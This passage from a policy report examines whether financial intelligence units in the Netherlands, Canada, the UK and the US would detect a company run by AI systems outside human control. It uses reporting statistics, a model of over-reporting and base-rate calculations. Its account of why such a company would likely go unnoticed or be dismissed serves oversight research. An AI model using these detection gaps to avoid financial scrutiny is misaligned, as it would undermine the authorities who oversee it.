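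On balance, wide records have some value in case an AI-run company later turns to crime or sabotage. They would help much less with a company that only grows richer, because no attack or offence would prompt anyone to search them, and the Canadian reports omit the money it keeps.

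## Whether anyone would notice the reports

Records of an AI-run company's payments are useful only if someone finds them, and FIUs receive far more reports than their staff could read. In 2025 the Dutch FIU received 3,055,362 unusual transactions and declared 92,043 suspicious, equal to 3 per cent of the number received, according to FIU-Nederland's *2025 Jaaroverzicht*. At the end of that year it had the equivalent of 114 full-time employees, not counting contractors. If all of them, including managers and IT staff, only read reports, each would have to review about 27,000 transactions a year, or more than 120 every working day.

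Analysts therefore have to search the database for particular people and patterns. About half of the suspicious transactions, 47,047, involved people whom investigators had already registered as suspects. Another 7,451 came from investigators' requests for help with a current case. The FIU found the remaining 37,545 through its own investigations, which begin with tips, searches on a theme or requests from abroad. Nobody has registered the test company as a suspect, so the FIU would probably find it only through one of these investigations.

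### Dutch results by trigger

Objective indicators produced 60 per cent of the Dutch reports in 2025 but only about 13 per cent of the suspicious transactions. The second figure is an average of three groups, weighted by the number of transactions in each: 13 per cent in the FIU's own investigations, 19 per cent in answers to requests, and 12 per cent in matches with known suspects. The yields below are calculated from these percentages.

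| Trigger | Reports in 2025 | Declared suspicious in 2025 | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective indicators | about 1,833,000 | about 11,900 | 0.65% |
| Subjective indicator | about 1,222,000 | about 80,100 | 6.6% |
| All | 3,055,362 | 92,043 | 3.0% |

A report based on a bank's own judgement was thus about ten times as likely to lead the FIU to declare a transaction suspicious as one based on a fixed amount. The comparison is rough, because some transactions that the FIU declared suspicious in 2025 may have reached it in earlier years. Banks may also count transactions differently, with one reporting a hundred linked payments as a single transaction and another reporting each payment separately.

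Foreign payments also exaggerate the difference. Payment processors sent 1.39 million of the reports, and 90 per cent of those had no link with the Netherlands except that a Dutch firm handled the payment. If none of these foreign payments led to a declaration, and they made up the same share of the processors' objective and subjective reports, then excluding them would give yields of about 1.7 per cent for objective reports and 7.4 per cent for subjective ones. The subjective yield would still be higher, but only by a factor of between four and five.

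The English version of FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* sometimes translates "unusual" as "suspicious". At one point it mentions over 3 million suspicious transactions, more than thirty times the real number.

The test company's one Dutch report, on its card purchase of 18,000, is an objective report, the less productive kind. FIU-Nederland uses credit card payments above €15,000 as its example of this kind. Such reports usually have little context and often don't give analysts a starting point, though they can add detail about someone's wealth or purchases once an analysis is under way. The FIU's own investigations led it to declare about 4,900 objectively reported transactions suspicious in 2025, or one for every 375 it received.

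Results also differ by sector:

| Sector | Reports in 2025 | Share based on judgement | Declared suspicious | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment processors | 1,386,790 | 11% | 8,744 | 0.6% |
| Banks | 630,461 | 89% | 58,013 | 9.2% |
| Crypto exchange services | 327,826 | 7% | 8,549 | 2.6% |
| Credit card companies | 191,008 | 93% | 1,252 | 0.7% |
| Accountants | 3,810 | 98% | 558 | 14.6% |
| Notaries | 1,052 | 97% | 308 | 29.3% |

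Notaries and accountants send few reports, but the FIU finds a large share of them useful. This matters for the test company because its accountant would see its accumulation most clearly. Among sectors that rely on judgement, only the credit card companies have a share of useful reports as low as the payment processors'.

### Canada, the UK and the US

FINTRAC disclosed about 2 per cent of the reports it received in 2023–24. The next year its disclosures contained 511,480 reports. Of these, 83 per cent were in disclosures prompted by law-enforcement agencies, and 11,956, or 2.3 per cent, were in the 622 disclosures FINTRAC made on its own initiative. If FINTRAC again disclosed about 2 per cent of the reports it received, only around one in 2,000 reached another agency because FINTRAC itself had noticed something.

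So the reports on a company nobody has asked about are unlikely to be noticed, even if there are 72 of them. The chances would be much better if an agency asked about the company. The average disclosure contained 187 reports, so FINTRAC could easily include all 72 if it had legal grounds to disclose them. FINTRAC also regularly sends disclosures to the security service, CSIS, which received 335 of the 6,236 packages that year.

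Better software could help FINTRAC find more on its own. Chouiekh reports that the federal government set aside 29.6 million Canadian dollars over five years for a new platform in its 2022 budget. FINTRAC had spent 13.3 million by February 2026, but the auditor general still found it struggling with outdated technology.

The UK FIU received 866,616 SARs in the year to March 2025, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. Of these, 57,666 (about 6.7 per cent) asked for a defence against money laundering. The FIU sent 1,101 reports on terrorist financing to counter-terrorism police, about one in 800 SARs. The annexes do not count how many other reports investigators used, so they have no figure equivalent to the Dutch yield.

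The same annexes show that companies outside the regulated sector rarely volunteer information. IT and software businesses filed 46 SARs in the whole year, which suggests that the test company's data-centre operators would be unlikely to report it.

A reporting system with a low yield can still have value, because one very good report can justify many useless ones if someone picks it out in time. The UK requests for a defence led to 2,048 measures to freeze or recover assets, worth £383 million in total, and one request accounted for more than £103 million of that, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*. In an earlier year, to March 2023, SARs of all kinds contributed to 36 per cent of the value of assets the authorities denied to suspected criminals (Home Office's *Economic Crime Plan 2* (2025)).

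The United States receives the most reports. FinCEN received about 4.6 million SARs and more than 20 million cash reports in its 2023 financial year. It does not sort them into unusual and suspicious, and investigators can search the database themselves, so there is no simple yield figure for the United States either.

### Why banks report too much

Banks have good reason to send more reports than an FIU can use. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) presents the first formal economic model of this over-reporting. In the model, banks monitor transactions and report some of them, and the government uses the reports to decide whom to investigate. A bank can be fined for failing to report laundering, but an unnecessary report costs it very little.

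A simplified version of the argument fits in one line. A bank reports a transaction if

p × q × F > c

where p is the probability, in the bank's view, that the transaction is laundering, q is the chance that the authorities later discover a case the bank did not report, F is the fine, and c is the cost of a report. Take the Dutch government's estimate of €37 for c, and assume a q of 10 per cent and a fine of €100,000. The bank then reports any transaction that it thinks is more than 0.37 per cent likely to be laundering. If the fine rises to €1 million, the threshold drops to 0.037 per cent, or about one chance in 2,700. The FIU still receives every strong case it received before, but now has to find them among many more weak ones.

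At the extreme, a bank reports everything, so its reports don't show which customers deserve attention. This is the "crying wolf" of the title. Takáts would keep some fines, because without them banks would have little reason to monitor customers properly, but he objects to excessive ones. He proposes lowering them and charging banks a fee for each report.

The model describes reports that depend on judgement. Legislators, rather than banks' nervousness, determine how many threshold reports an FIU receives. Analysts can also set these reports aside easily because each one is labelled with its indicator. Reports that banks file only to protect themselves are harder to filter out because they look like genuine suspicions.

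A duty to report customers "outside effective human control" would be especially likely to cause defensive reporting, because banks could rarely be certain which customers it covered. Since banks would face a large fine for missing a case and none for a false alarm, their safest policy would be to report every heavily automated business.

### Fixed rules or the bank's own judgement

Under *rule-based* reporting, the law lists the transactions a bank must report. Under *risk-based* reporting, the bank decides where the risks are and reports what it finds suspicious. The United States and Europe moved towards the second approach to reduce over-reporting. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, found that in most countries this instead led businesses to file more reports of lower quality, because they feared sanctions for not reporting. The Netherlands was their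 exception, with fewer and better reports.

The Dutch exception did not last. The yield was still about 23 per cent in 2004, but by 2025 it had fallen to 3 per cent and the number of reports was 17 times as high. This is weak evidence against risk-based reporting, because payment processors and crypto exchange services sent more than half of the 2025 reports and based most of them on fixed amounts. Fixed rules can quickly flood an FIU with reports, as had already happened with the high-risk-country indicator.

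The credit card companies provide a better test of the crying-wolf model, because their reports rely on judgement and pressure from a supervisor suddenly increased. The Dutch central bank told them to report all forms of fraud, including past cases where necessary. The figures for the three years are:

| Year | Reports from credit card companies | Declared suspicious | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10,771 | 1,027 | 9.5% |
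| 2024 | 421,189 | 1,659 | 0.4% |
| 2025 | 191,008 | 1,252 | 0.7% |

Reports rose 39-fold in 2024, while suspicious transactions rose by about 60 per cent. This fits Takáts's prediction that pressure dilutes the information in reports. The additional reports may still have had some value, because the FIU ended up with more suspicious transactions than before. The 2024 total was unusually high because the companies were catching up on earlier years.

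Evidence from Italy points the other way. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses data from the Bank of Italy and the Italian FIU. It compares changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks over the same period, to remove trends common to both groups. Inspected banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially if the authorities took further action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

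The Italian and Dutch findings are compatible. An inspector can make a bank look harder at its customers, which produces good reports as well as bad ones, while an instruction to report a whole category of transactions mainly increases the number of reports. For AI-run companies, this suggests that having inspectors check whether banks understand who makes their customers' decisions would work better than telling banks to report every automated customer.

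The yield can also fall for reasons inside the FIU, because an FIU that is short of analysts will pass on fewer reports however good they are. The yield of Dutch banks' reports fell from 18 per cent in 2023 to 9 per cent in 2025, although the banks sent slightly fewer reports. FIU-Nederland attributes the drop in case files from its own investigations partly to the departure of experienced investigators and to the time others spent training newcomers and testing new software.

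### How many alerts would be right

Software that searches for AI-run companies would face an additional problem, because such companies are rare. Even an accurate search produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something uncommon. If b is the share of accounts that an AI system controls, d the share of those that the search detects, and f the share of other accounts that it flags by mistake, the proportion of alerts that are correct is

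bd / (bd + f(1 − b))

The numbers in this example are invented. A country has one million business accounts, of which 1,000 belong to companies run by AI systems outside effective human control. The first column shows a search based on payment patterns, which finds 90 per cent of these companies but also flags 5 per cent of the rest. The second column shows the same search with 20,000 AI-run companies. In the third, banks instead ask each customer whether a person reviews its decisions. Only 60 per cent of the AI-run companies admit that nobody does, but very few others give that answer by mistake.

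| | Payment patterns, 1,000 AI-run companies | Payment patterns, 20,000 AI-run companies | Customer's answer, 1,000 AI-run companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Correct alerts | 900 | 18,000 | 600 |
| False alarms | 49,950 | 49,000 | about 500 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 1.8% | 27% | 55% |

If there were 1,000 AI-run companies, an analyst who investigated every alert from the pattern search would find a company with human managers 98 times out of 100. The same software would become much more useful as AI-run companies became common, but by then a government might have wanted the information for years.

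Asking customers finds fewer of the companies, and mainly the honest ones, but wastes far less time.

The share of alerts that matter also depends on what the state wants to know. If it wants to measure how much money AI systems control, all 900 correct alerts in the first column are useful. If it is looking for dangerous systems, and one in a hundred AI-run companies is run by one, only nine of the 50,850 alerts matter, or about one in 5,650. The Dutch FIU gets a far higher yield from its objective indicators.

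### What analysts search for now

FIU-Nederland groups its searches by theme, based on investigators' priorities, the aims of its partnerships, the national risk assessment and FATF's priorities. In 2025 the themes included organised crime, cybercrime, healthcare fraud, corruption, human exploitation, sanctions evasion and terrorist financing. FINTRAC's recent work has a similar focus, with special attention to fentanyl. Fraud and drug offences were most often linked to its disclosures in 2024–25.

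None of the four FIUs appears to have published an indicator of control by an AI system. They have focused more on criminals who use AI. FinCEN, for example, published warning signs of deepfake identity documents in November 2024. Those signs could help a bank catch a fraudster with a false passport, but they wouldn't help it spot the test company, whose director is a real person who has told the truth.

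An existing search might still find the test company by accident. Analysts in the Fintell Alliance, a partnership between the Dutch FIU and several banks, have looked at taxi firms that have only one driver on paper and pay no wages to others, but take in more than €1 million, which is too much for one driver. In a healthcare case, the FIU noticed unusually high profits and very low labour costs. The test company has an income of 12 million, one director and no payroll, so it would look similar if an analyst saw its accounts.

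The resemblance would be misleading, because analysts in the taxi cases also found criminal payments and payments from unrelated third parties, and the healthcare case involved suspected fraud. An analyst who examined the test company would learn that software does the work and would have no reason to investigate further. The FIU would have noticed an AI-run company but treated it as a false alarm.

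FIUs can change what banks look for. After the Dutch FIU drew attention to labour exploitation and to schemes that exchange criminal cash for bank transfers, it received more reports with signs of each. A published description of AI-run companies might have a similar effect.

It could take longer to make those reports useful. At the end of 2024 the FIU sent banks instructions on how to report common types of payment fraud consistently. Getting consistent reports proved harder than the FIU had expected, and it spent so much of 2025 giving feedback on the data that it had to postpone part of the analysis until 2026. Banks would have less experience to draw on than they do with fraud, because few have ever had a customer with no human decision-maker.

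Labelling crypto addresses is a more direct method, and could suit the variant of the test company that runs from its own wallet. Firms that analyse blockchains work with the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that fights child sexual abuse material, to label addresses linked to its sale. An exchange receives an alert when a customer sends money to a labelled address, and then reports the payment. Dutch reports related to this material rose considerably in 2025. The same firms could label wallets known to belong to AI systems, but somebody would first have to find out who or what held the keys.
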